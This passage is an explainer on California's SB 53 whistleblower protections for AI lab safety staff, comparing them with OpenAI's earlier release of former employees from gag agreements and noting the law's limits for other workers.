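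SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, again included whistleblower protections. It bars large developers from punishing or silencing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires them to give those staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. This covers part of what the letter had asked for. But the protection applies only to employees whose job includes assessing or managing such risks, so a product engineer who discovers a problem may have none under this law.

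Staff deserve some of the credit, though it is hard to say how much. The protections were in the earlier bill before the letter, so the signatories did not invent them, but the OpenAI dispute gave legislators a vivid example of why they were needed. The employees had less success on testing and release, because California passed the milder bill rather than the stricter one they had supported.

Legislation also took much longer. OpenAI freed its former staff within a week of the Vox report, while California's SB 53 took effect 19 months after the letter. But OpenAI's concession did not help staff at Google DeepMind, whose contracts still had a lifetime gag when Sofia Liguori resigned in 2026. SB 53 covers every large developer, although it may not help Liguori's former colleagues in London.

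The law also gives staff warnings more force. If a lab skips a test that its framework requires, a safety researcher there can now report it to California's attorney general as a breach of the law, whereas in 2024 the researcher could only have reported that the lab had broken a voluntary commitment.
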